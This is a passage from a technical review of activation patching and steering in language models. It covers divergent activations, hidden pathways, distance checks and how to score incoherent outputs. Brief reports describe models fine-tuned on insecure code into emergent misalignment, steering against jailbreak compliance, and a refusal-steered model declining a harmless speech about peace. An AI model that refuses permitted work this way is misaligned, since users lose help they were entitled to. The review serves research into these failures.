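where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every ordinary input and therefore cancel. The recipient (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and the donor (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h₂ produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which also gives −1. On ordinary inputs, the difference between the outputs comes entirely from h₃ and h₄. They think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

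### Divergence in language models

Grant and colleagues call an activation outside the natural distribution a divergent representation. They looked for divergence after three kinds of intervention:

- adding the difference between two conditions' means, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct;
- replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them, in the same model;
- swapping subspaces with a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), in a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters.

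They compared the edited activations with the natural ones that each edit was meant to imitate. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For example, if the natural values are 0 and 4 and the edited values are 1 and 5, the earth mover's distance is 1. They also measured how far each edited activation was from the nearest natural activations and from a flat surface fitted through nearby ones, and estimated the density of natural activations around it.

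For all three interventions, edited activations were farther from natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. This result is relevant to projection patching because the first intervention is a fixed shift along a difference-of-means direction and the third swaps several projections at once. Grant and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show that conclusions from these methods are wrong.

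### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A divergence is harmless to a claim if it doesn't affect the computation that the claim is about. Let ψ be the function that later layers compute and X the set of activations of interest. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null-space as

N(ψ, X) = {δ : ψ(x + δ) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

It contains every change δ that leaves the output the same for all these activations, including any movement along a disconnected direction.

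A patch can also break the correlation between two features without changing the output. Suppose h₂ is naturally 1 when h₁ is low and 5 when h₁ is high, and the later layers use only the sign of h₂. Changing h₂ from 5 to 1 while h₁ stays high creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because both values are positive. This divergence from natural activations could still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer whose activations do change. Grant and colleagues therefore hold that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim.

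Pernicious divergence activates a dormant pathway, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. Their example is a small circuit with three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5),
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5),
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The circuit answers A if the units' sum is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two table rows extend their example with ordinary projection patches along the same direction.

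| Activation | Entries | Units u₁, u₂, u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| Class A, second case | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| Class B, first case | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Class B, second case | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B plus the mean difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus the mean difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
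| First B, projection patched from A | (0.33, 0.33, 1, −0.33) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| Second B, projection patched from A | (0.67, 0.67, 1, 0.33) | 0.33, 0.17, 0 | A |

Adding the mean difference switches the first B activation to A through u₃, which is inactive for all four natural activations. The same edit switches the second B activation to A through u₁, which class A also uses. Whether an edit is pernicious can therefore depend on the recipient.

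The fixed shift activates the hidden pathway here because it overshoots. Both class-A activations have a projection of 0.58, while the class-B projections are 0 and −0.58. Adding 0.87 to each class-B projection takes the first past the natural class-A value. Setting both projections to 0.58 instead leaves u₃ at 0 for both recipients. The first recipient then does not switch, and the second switches through units that class A normally uses.

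Grant and colleagues suggest testing for pernicious divergence by moving the edited activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of the class-A activations, which contains all their weighted averages. In this example, doing so removes the switch to A, and they conclude that the divergence caused it. But an average of natural activations is not necessarily natural. The nearest point for both edited B activations is the class-A mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit classifies as B. The test therefore also rejects the second edit, even though it worked through an ordinary unit.

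Some effects of divergence appear only in untested contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, another signal can produce a third answer, C. After the first edit in the table, the circuit answers C when this signal exceeds 0.75, but with natural activations the signal must exceed 1.25. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss the difference. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and note that no practical test can cover every context.

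For cases where the behavioural null-space is the right standard, they propose an approximate check. The experimenter

1. finds the natural activations closest to the patched one and fits a low-dimensional flat surface through them;
2. subtracts the nearest point on this surface from the patched activation, leaving the divergence δ;
3. adds δ to many natural activations and measures the largest change in the output.

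δ counts as harmless if the change is below a chosen tolerance. This classification depends on the number of neighbours, the dimension of the surface, the tolerance and the contexts tested.

### A training loss that penalises divergence

When the experimenter learns the direction by training, the objective can penalise divergence. Grant and colleagues used the counterfactual latent (CL) loss,

L_CL = ½‖h' − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h', h_CL),

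where h' is the patched activation and h_CL is the average of natural activations that already have the intended combination of values. The total loss is εL_CL + L_DAS, in which L_DAS penalises wrong answers after the patch and ε sets the weight of the penalty. In the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing the accuracy of the patches.

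They also tested a modified loss on a small classifier with ten classes, two meaningful features and 16 dimensions of noise. This loss compared patched and natural activations only within the subspaces that DAS had found.

| Training loss | Earth mover's distance | Patches that gave the intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural loss | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Modified CL loss | 0.007 | 99.88% |

Accuracy was already nearly perfect, so lower divergence could hardly improve it. The CL loss also did better on subspaces trained on closely spaced classes and tested on widely spaced ones, or the reverse. Across 30 training runs, each 0.01 increase in divergence went with a fall of about 0.34 percentage points in accuracy on the other group of classes. Divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy, but the runs used different losses, which may have affected accuracy in other ways.

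The method needs natural activations with the right combination of values. The existing data for the language model contained few, so Grant and colleagues generated a suitable token sequence for each patch. The loss also reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and they acknowledge that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller. The loss cannot improve a direction fixed in advance, such as a difference of means.

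### Why distance does not decide whether an effect is valid

The later layers can process an activation abnormally even when it is close to natural ones. In the three-unit circuit, the input to u₃ is exactly 0 for both natural class-A activations, so a tiny step in the wrong direction activates u₃.

Similarity measures can also be too coarse to detect distribution shift. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steering, patching and adding noise to Gemma 3 all left activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. But about 95% of pairs of natural activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997, so they share a large common component. An edited activation with a similarity of 0.992 would pass a cut-off of 0.99 yet be less similar to the original than most natural activations are to one another.

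The same experiments show that how far a patch moves the activations does not determine the size of its effect. At layer 25, patches at two adjacent token positions both produced activations with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the originals, but one recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence and the other −1.4%. This is good evidence that a disturbance of that size doesn't affect confidence at every position. It doesn't show that the effective patch used an ordinary pathway, because later layers may respond differently to the two positions.

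A large distance does not disprove an effect either. If the later layers use only the first of the two correlated entries, they respond to (2, −2) exactly as they respond to the donor, even though the distance is 12.6. Checking whether the model then uses the new value correctly is a better test in such a case.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran such a test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. They trained it to track a state through a sequence of moves, writing the state down after each one. One part of the state was a bit that each move updated by a known rule. They edited the activation on a token that stated the current bit, without changing the text. The edit added the difference between the average activations for the two bit values, within a 16-dimensional subspace.

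In two versions of the task, the next bit matched the rule's prediction from the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after edits in random subspaces. When the experimenters changed the upcoming move, the model's answer changed as the rule required. An edit that merely favoured one answer would not produce this pattern. This match with the rule is the evidence for normal processing, and it doesn't depend on how close the edited activation was to natural ones.

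### The divergence check in reward-lens

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes software that applies these ideas to reward models, which score replies to guide the training of language models. The software patches the output of an attention component or MLP from one reply into another and measures the change in score. An optional check estimates the mean and covariance of each component's natural outputs and flags a patched output if its Mahalanobis distance from that mean is above 2.

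The check classifies a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference between the two replies' scores, and as pernicious otherwise. It then calculates a reliability score, which is 1 minus the share of components with pernicious patches, and warns the user if the score is below 0.7. For a model with 64 components, the warning appears once 20 of them have pernicious patches.

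These thresholds are conventions that Nadaf does not derive from data. Nadaf reports no experiment that uses the check and describes it as only a partial mitigation. A distance of 2 is a familiar cut-off for a single quantity, but natural distances grow with the number of dimensions. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of natural activations from their own mean equals the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions, as in one of Nadaf's models, a typical natural activation is about 64 from the mean. The formula as written would flag nearly every activation. It would even flag the natural donor in the two-entry example, which has a distance of 2.03. With fewer than 4,096 samples, Σ would also have no inverse unless the experimenter simplified or regularised it.

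Under the 10% rule, a large effect from an unusual patch counts as a sign of a spurious pathway, but a direction that the model really uses would also have a large effect. A small effect could come from a dormant change whose effect appears in another context. Nadaf cites Grant and colleagues for the claim that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects is spurious. Grant and colleagues demonstrated hidden pathways in constructed networks, but did not measure how common such pathways are in language models.

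A cut-off based on natural data is easier to justify. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) reduces the activations to their main principal components, then sets the limit at the 95th percentile of the observed Mahalanobis distances. If the two entries in the earlier example are normally distributed, this limit is about 2.4, so the donor falls within it and the patched activation exceeds it.

The reduction makes the covariance easier to estimate, but can hide the unnatural part of an edit. The main component of the two correlated entries is (0.71, 0.71), and the projection of (2, −2) onto it is 0. If the experimenter kept only this component, the patched activation would look average. Unnatural combinations are often most visible in the low-variance components, so an experimenter who discards those should also measure how much of the edit lies outside the remaining components.

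### Practical precautions and their costs

Closely matched prompt pairs reduce the risk of creating activations the model would not produce. If the donor and recipient differ only in the feature under study, the rest of the recipient's activation is more likely to be compatible with the donor's projection. However, matching makes the shift smaller, so detecting an effect usually requires more pairs, and the conclusion covers a narrower set of prompts. When two features always occur together, a matched pair may not exist.

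Another precaution is to keep the target inside the observed range, which is most informative when it comes from prompts that resemble the recipient. Finding that range can require many examples, and staying within it rules out large edits that might show whether a direction can affect the output at all. With only the weaker of their two targets, Zavattari and colleagues would have found just a small effect in four of their five model families, but that effect is better evidence about the models' normal behaviour.

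A dose curve shows how the effect changes with the size of the edit. It should include no edit, the donor's natural value and several values between them, with any extrapolated values marked separately. Shih and colleagues show why the natural value matters. They gave models prompts with either correct examples of a task or examples with shuffled answers, then tried to restore the correct behaviour on the shuffled prompts by editing the final token's activations at one layer. Qwen's task was to change verbs to the past tense, and Llama's was to translate English into Spanish. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of patching in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one.

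| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Steering vector at full length | 54.4% | 82.4% |

The full-length steering vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, three other directions built from task data had effects of 61% to 67% at the same length, so the large effect was not specific to the steering vector. In Llama, the other directions had little or negative effect. The natural-sized edit failed in both models, but so did patching the whole natural activation, which suggests changing this token at one layer is not enough. The experimenters chose these tasks and layers for strong steering, so the results don't show how common the pattern is.

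The shape of a dose curve is weaker evidence than it may appear. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) patched Llama-3-8B-Instruct along a category direction at four doses. The effect rose steadily with the dose at layers 5 and 16, but the model's confidence changed by 0.621 at layer 5 and only 0.018 at layer 16. Nadaf obtained nearly straight lines when adding six concept directions to a reward model at strengths from −2 to 2. Each slope was 2.8 to 2.9 times the cosine between that concept's direction and the direction the model uses to compute its score. By default, the software adds the concept after the last layer, where only a rescaling step and a weighted sum remain, so almost any direction would give a nearly straight line. Nadaf also did not state how the strengths relate to the concepts' natural projections.

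Each dose needs another run of the model on every pair and gives the experimenter another result to choose from.

Intermediate doses can produce less natural activations than either no patch or a full patch. Suppose natural activations lie on a circle and the patch moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in a straight line. Halfway, it reaches (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar problem in a language model whose activations followed a curve as the mean of a distribution varied from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line pushed the predictions away from the intended distribution, while following the fitted curve kept them closer. However, following the curve requires estimating it first, and it changes several directions together, so it no longer tests a single projection.

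The most direct check is to compare the patched run with ordinary prompts whose activations combine the donor's projection with values close to the recipient's on the other relevant features. For truth and plausibility, these could be statements that are true but improbable, or false but plausible. If the model's answers and activations on these prompts are similar to those in the patched run, it is more credible that the patched result reflects normal processing. Such prompts can be hard to write, and the experimenter has to know which other features matter. If no ordinary prompt produces the combination, the patch can still test what the network can do, but the experimenter has no natural behaviour to compare it with.

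Norm checks are the easiest precaution. The experimenter records the length of the activation before and after the edit, and compares the length of the edit with that of natural differences between prompts. This would reveal steering vectors 26 or 77 times the natural size. It is less useful for an ordinary projection patch, because the shift along v cannot be longer than the whole difference between donor and recipient.

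An activation with a normal length can still be unnatural, as (2, −2) shows. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) found that transformer layers treat natural activations differently from synthetic ones of the same length. The synthetic activations' growth in length gradually approached the natural pattern over later layers, which may mean the model moves them towards a more natural region. If the same happened to a patched activation, later layers could weaken or change the edit before it reached the output.

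A more ambitious approach is to learn the distribution of natural activations without assuming it is normal. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model, a kind of generative network often used for images, on a language model's activations. The diffusion model can then move an edited activation towards the natural distribution. However, the experimenter has to train and validate this second model, and its correction may change the projection that the patch set or the features that the patch was supposed to hold fixed. The experimenter needs to measure both again after the correction, because the final edit may no longer be a projection patch.

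## Incoherent outputs and how to score them

An unnatural activation can make the edited model repeat a phrase, break a required format or write about something unrelated to the prompt. Such an output is neither the recipient's answer nor the donor's, and how the experimenter counts it can make a weak effect look strong.

### How an edit makes the text incoherent

A shift that is too large can make the output incoherent. The next layer rescales the activation, so a large edit shrinks everything else in it. If the experimenter adds a vector five times as long as the activation and at right angles to it, the original activation is only 1/√26, or about 20%, as long as the result. The later layers then receive nearly the same input regardless of the prompt.

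A large shift can also favour particular words directly. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) steered small models by adding directions built from unembedding vectors. One direction was the average unembedding vector of tokens that open a cautious reply, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for tokens typical of a confident reply, such as "The", "Paris" and "Tokyo". At excessive strengths, Gemma 2 2B wrote "Paris Paris Paris" and Llama 3.2 1B wrote "TokTokTok". Galeone and colleagues attribute the Llama loop to a mechanism that copies names. A simpler explanation is that subtracting a large multiple of this direction raises the logits of "Paris" and "Tokyo" at every step.

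An edit can also conflict with the unedited prompt. Suppose a patch at the final token makes a model choose the calculator when the user has asked about the weather in Reykjavik. The model still attends to the original request, so it may open a calculator call and put "Reykjavik" where the numbers should go. Yu and colleagues told the model to reply with only a tool's name, so they would not have seen this in their tool-choice experiment.

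Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) give a real example of such a conflict in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. They steered a model towards refusal and asked it for a speech promoting peace. The model kept to the prompt's topic and called peace a noble goal, but the edit made it decline on the grounds that the speech might seem to glorify violence.

Repeating the edit at every generated token makes recovery harder, because every later token's activation is edited too. The model also takes its own text as input, so one repetition makes the next more likely. If the edit lowers the logit of the token that ends the reply, the text continues until it reaches the length limit.

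In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured how often replies became repetitive when they steered models by adding a direction to the activations at every generated token. The directions came from stories about opposed concepts, such as optimism and pessimism. They flagged a reply if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. The table gives the rates at each model's best layer and the highest steering strength they used, which was half the average length of an activation.

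| Model | Flagged when steered towards the concept | Flagged when steered towards its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.6% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.5% | 19.1% |
| gemma-2-9b | 0.6% | 1.9% |

Reversing the sign roughly tripled the rate in each model, although the edit had the same length.

### What a first-token measure misses

A logit difference depends on the logits of only two tokens. Suppose a patch lowers the logit of "weather" from 12 to 6 and the logit of "calculator" from 9 to 8. The difference changes sign, so the experimenter records a flip. But if a line break now has a logit of 14 and no other token comes close, the model writes a line break more than 99% of the time.

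Even a correct first token says little about the rest of the reply, as Ruscio and Thompson found when they generated full answers.

Some behaviours, such as writing in verse, can't be identified from a single token, so it helps to measure the probability of a whole reply. To choose which attention heads to steer, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues patched in each head's output from a contrasting prompt, such as one that asked for verse instead of prose. They then measured the log-probability of the contrasting reply minus that of the original reply.

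This measure can still miss incoherence. The model receives the fixed reply as input at each step, so its own mistakes can't build up. The difference can also rise while both replies become less likely. Suppose the log-probabilities of the original and contrasting replies start at −40 and −90, and a patch lowers them to −120 and −100. The difference rises from −50 to 20, even though the contrasting reply has become about 22,000 times less likely. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore evaluated their steering on text that the model generated freely.

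### Why fluent text does not prove a natural state

After a single edit at the final prompt token, the unedited activations at later tokens can keep the text fluent even if the model would never produce the edited activation itself. Zavattari and colleagues found that 99% of one model's edited replies were well-formed actions. This is good evidence against general damage, but not evidence that the edit worked through a pathway the model ordinarily uses. A dormant pathway can also produce exactly the donor's answer, as in the three-unit network.

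Fluent text can also make little sense. Scherbakov and colleagues asked Llama for a short post on whether trying a new food is fun or awful, and steered it towards formality. The model replied that trying a new food is essential to ensure that the food meets the required standards. The sentence is grammatical and formal, and it would pass a check for repetition.

Conversely, incoherent text doesn't show that a direction is irrelevant, because a smaller shift along it might have changed the answer cleanly.

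### How the scoring rule decides the result

Suppose 100 prompts all give answer A without a patch, and the donor's answer is B. The table shows three made-up patches and three ways to score them.

| Patch | Coherent B | A | Incoherent | No longer A | B over all prompts | B among coherent outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested direction | 40 | 25 | 35 | 75% | 40% | 62% |
| Random direction, same size | 5 | 60 | 35 | 40% | 5% | 8% |
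| Tested direction, twice the size | 15 | 5 | 80 | 95% | 15% | 75% |

A rule that counts every output that is no longer A as a success also counts incoherent outputs as successes. The random patch scores 40% under this rule, although it produces B only 5% of the time. Doubling the size of the real patch raises its score from 75% to 95%, while the number of B answers falls from 40 to 15.

Subtracting the random patch's score corrects this only if both patches cause the same amount of incoherence. Here they do, and the difference is 35 percentage points whether the experimenter counts every output that is no longer A or only the outputs that are B, as a share of all prompts. If the random patch had instead produced 5 B, 90 A and 5 incoherent outputs, the difference would be 65 points under the first rule and still 35 under the second.

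Scoring only the coherent outputs introduces selection bias, because the patch affects which prompts remain. The 35 prompts that became incoherent may be those where the model favoured A most strongly, so that the edit conflicted with the rest of the activation. The other 65 would then be the easiest to switch, and 62% would overstate how well the patch works across all prompts. The comparison with a random direction is also less reliable, because the two patches may leave different prompts to score.

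Using the 62% figure means assuming that the 35 incoherent cases, if coherent, would have split between A and B in the same proportions as the rest. The rate would be 40% if none of them would have been B, and 75% if all of them would have been. These lower and upper limits are the scores under the other two rules.

The rate of B over all prompts is the best main result. It doesn't count incoherent outputs as successes, and it uses the same prompts in every comparison. But a patch that breaks every output scores 0%, the same as a patch that changes nothing, so the experimenter should also report the three counts.

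### Judging concept, relevance and fluency separately

Free text has no fixed A and B, so a judge has to decide whether each reply shows the intended behaviour. Scherbakov and colleagues used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to draft neutral prompts and kept 24 for each of 1,035 pairs of concepts. They then steered three other models towards both sides at strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 times the average activation length. The model that had drafted the prompts also gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2 in separate calls: one for expressing the concept (c), one for relevance to the prompt (i) and one for fluency (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

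H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. A reply that expresses the concept and stays on topic but is incomprehensible gets 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

At the best layer and strength, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for gemma. Higher strengths increased expression of the concept but reduced relevance and fluency. When the experimenters steered Qwen towards the opposite concepts, its scores improved most over unsteered replies at a strength of 0.25. The improvement was smaller at 0.5, where 47% of replies were repetitive. The experimenters kept the flagged replies in the averages, so the scores avoid the selection bias described above. The separate scores are still necessary, because a fluent reply without the concept and a garbled reply full of it both have an H of 0.

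Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used a stricter rule on three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. A reply counted as a success only if the judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave it the highest mark on all three criteria. This is equivalent to counting B over all prompts. They used patching to choose the attention heads, but they steered by adding vectors to the heads' outputs or overwriting those outputs, not by projection patching.

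Their judge agreed with a human evaluator on an average of 87% of decisions, ranging from 82% to 95% depending on the task. Errors at that rate matter most when true successes are rare. If a judge misclassified 13% of successes and 13% of failures, a random patch with a true success rate of 5% would score 17%, and a real patch with a true rate of 40% would score 43%. The gap between them would shrink from 35 points to 26.

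A successful, coherent output doesn't show that the choice of site mattered, either. When the task was to make feedback on poems less flattering, steering a random 3% of heads succeeded on every prompt. On a different dataset, steering even the best heads for this task succeeded only 10% to 30% of the time.

### When the aim is to remove a behaviour

If an edit is meant to stop a behaviour, there may be no particular answer B, so the obvious measure is the number of outputs without the behaviour. Incoherent outputs can also lack the behaviour, which makes a separate test of coherence more important. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, after which they often put code in replies to unrelated questions. The direction was the difference between the fine-tuned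 and original models' average activations. Syed subtracted multiples of it after the last layer, at the final prompt token, and counted how many of 115 replies contained code.

| Model | Replies with code, no edit | Replies with code, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 | 17 |

Syed counts a direction as causal only if subtracting it removes code from at least two replies "without incoherent outputs". The condition is sensible, but Syed doesn't give a test for incoherence or report how often it occurred. The automatic score measures only whether a reply contains code, so a meaningless reply without code counts as an improvement. A human check of 60 replies found no scoring errors, but it tested only whether code was detected correctly. The threshold of two replies is also too low, because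 the counts without any edit differed by 5 to 11 between two runs, though the falls in the table are much larger than that.

Controls of equal size make general damage a less likely explanation for these falls. In three models, no control had half the real direction's effect, and in Gemma a random direction did with one of four random seeds. Syed also translated directions from one model's activations to another's. Qwen's direction lowered Llama's count from 79 to 33, but random and orthogonal directions also had at least half that effect, and Syed concludes that such translated directions act as a general disruption. Only coherence rates could show whether the replies were still useful.

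The same difficulty arises in Scherbakov and colleagues' test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Steering Qwen lowered its average score for harmful compliance from 0.527 to 0.079. A random direction of equal size lowered the score about a third as much, to 0.377. Some of the reduction may come from garbled answers, which don't help an attacker. Scherbakov and colleagues also report that steering caused safety refusals on at most 0.6% of harmless prompts, but a low refusal rate doesn't show that the replies were coherent.

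### Choosing a dose that avoids general collapse

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, used a control task to detect general damage. They tested whether models trained on text and images use a direction that separates the two when reasoning about space in text alone. They removed a fraction α of each activation's projection onto that direction, rather than patching it. The main spatial task was to follow navigation instructions on a grid, and the control task was to evaluate expressions such as "True and not False".

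The experimenters chose the smallest dose, α, that reliably harmed the spatial task without making both tasks collapse. In Chameleon-7B, complete removal at one layer lowered spatial accuracy by 27.6 percentage points and raised control accuracy by 5.6, a difference of 33.2 points. Six of the ten model configurations used complete removal without a search for a dose. For two of the others, Emu3 and Janus-Pro, the experimenters repeated the search on half of the examples and tested the chosen dose on the other half. The difference there was still 9.6 to 20.0 points.

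The safe range can be very narrow. When layers 21 to 27 of a model called Liquid were edited, the difference was 5.6 points at α = 0.50 and 40.0 at α = 0.55. Performance on both tasks collapsed at α = 1, so testing only complete removal would have shown only general damage.

Accuracy on a control task is an indirect measure of coherence, because wrong and missing answers both count as incorrect. In Emu3, removing half of the projection in the early layers lowered spatial accuracy from 41.6% to 0.0%. The task asks yes-or-no questions, so even a model that always said "yes" would normally get some of them right. A score of zero suggests that most replies no longer contained a valid answer. The reported difference of 20.8 points between the spatial and control drops implies that control accuracy also fell by 20.8 points. The edit may therefore have disrupted the format of the answers as well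 as spatial reasoning, and counting invalid answers would help separate these effects.

### When a direction detects a behaviour but barely controls it

When a direction has a weak effect, experimenters may increase the steering strength, which makes incoherent output more likely. Galeone and colleagues compared a behaviour that was easy to steer in Gemma 2 2B with one that was not. The easy one was whether the model wrapped its JSON output in the marks that set off a block of code. Adding a direction in layers 20 to 25 at a strength of 3.5 removed the marks from every reply to 32 arithmetic questions. All the replies were valid JSON with the correct answer, so the experiment tested format and ability together. Full-state patching in the same layers also removed the marks in all ten cases tested.

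The harder behaviour was making up answers about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, but adding the difference of means between the two made the model refuse less often. The direction built from cautious and confident tokens worked better and lowered the rate of made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. That figure alone has the same weakness as the "no longer A" rule, because an incoherent reply such as "Paris Paris Paris" might not count as a made-up answer either.

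Their final test counted refusals instead. They rotated the direction 15 degrees towards another that promotes refusal and added the result at a strength of 15. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% on 30 questions with obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% on 30 subtler ones. On 55 questions about real things, the edit caused one wrong refusal and left the other answers about as accurate as before, which is good evidence against general damage. The test did not include the unrotated direction, so it doesn't show that the rotation helped. In a smaller comparison on 20 invented names, the two directions differed by one refusal.

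An intervention strength that is safe in one model may have no effect in another or make its output incoherent. The effective strengths were about 21% of the activation's length in Gemma, 6% in Llama and 2% in Qwen.

### What to report

The experimenter should fix the scoring rule before the final test and report the following:

1. The numbers of coherent donor answers, unchanged answers, other coherent answers and incoherent outputs, for every condition. The conditions should include the unedited model and the random directions, because small models sometimes write incoherent text without any edit.
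2. The rate of coherent donor answers over all prompts, as the main result. A rate among coherent outputs can appear beside it, with the number of outputs it excludes.
3. The share of replies with a valid format, such as a tool call that runs or an answer that is one of the permitted options. A program can check this more reliably than a judge can.
4. Performance on an unrelated task with the same edit, at the same layer, tokens and dose. A single edit at the end of the prompt may do little harm there, while the same edit at every token could do a lot.
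5. Full outputs chosen at random from each condition, including the failures. If ten random outputs are all coherent, the true rate of incoherence could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With 50 coherent outputs, the limit is about 6%.

If a language model scores the replies, it should do so without being told which condition each came from, and a person should check a sample of its scores from every condition. A model that agrees with people on unedited text may still misjudge the strange replies that edits produce.
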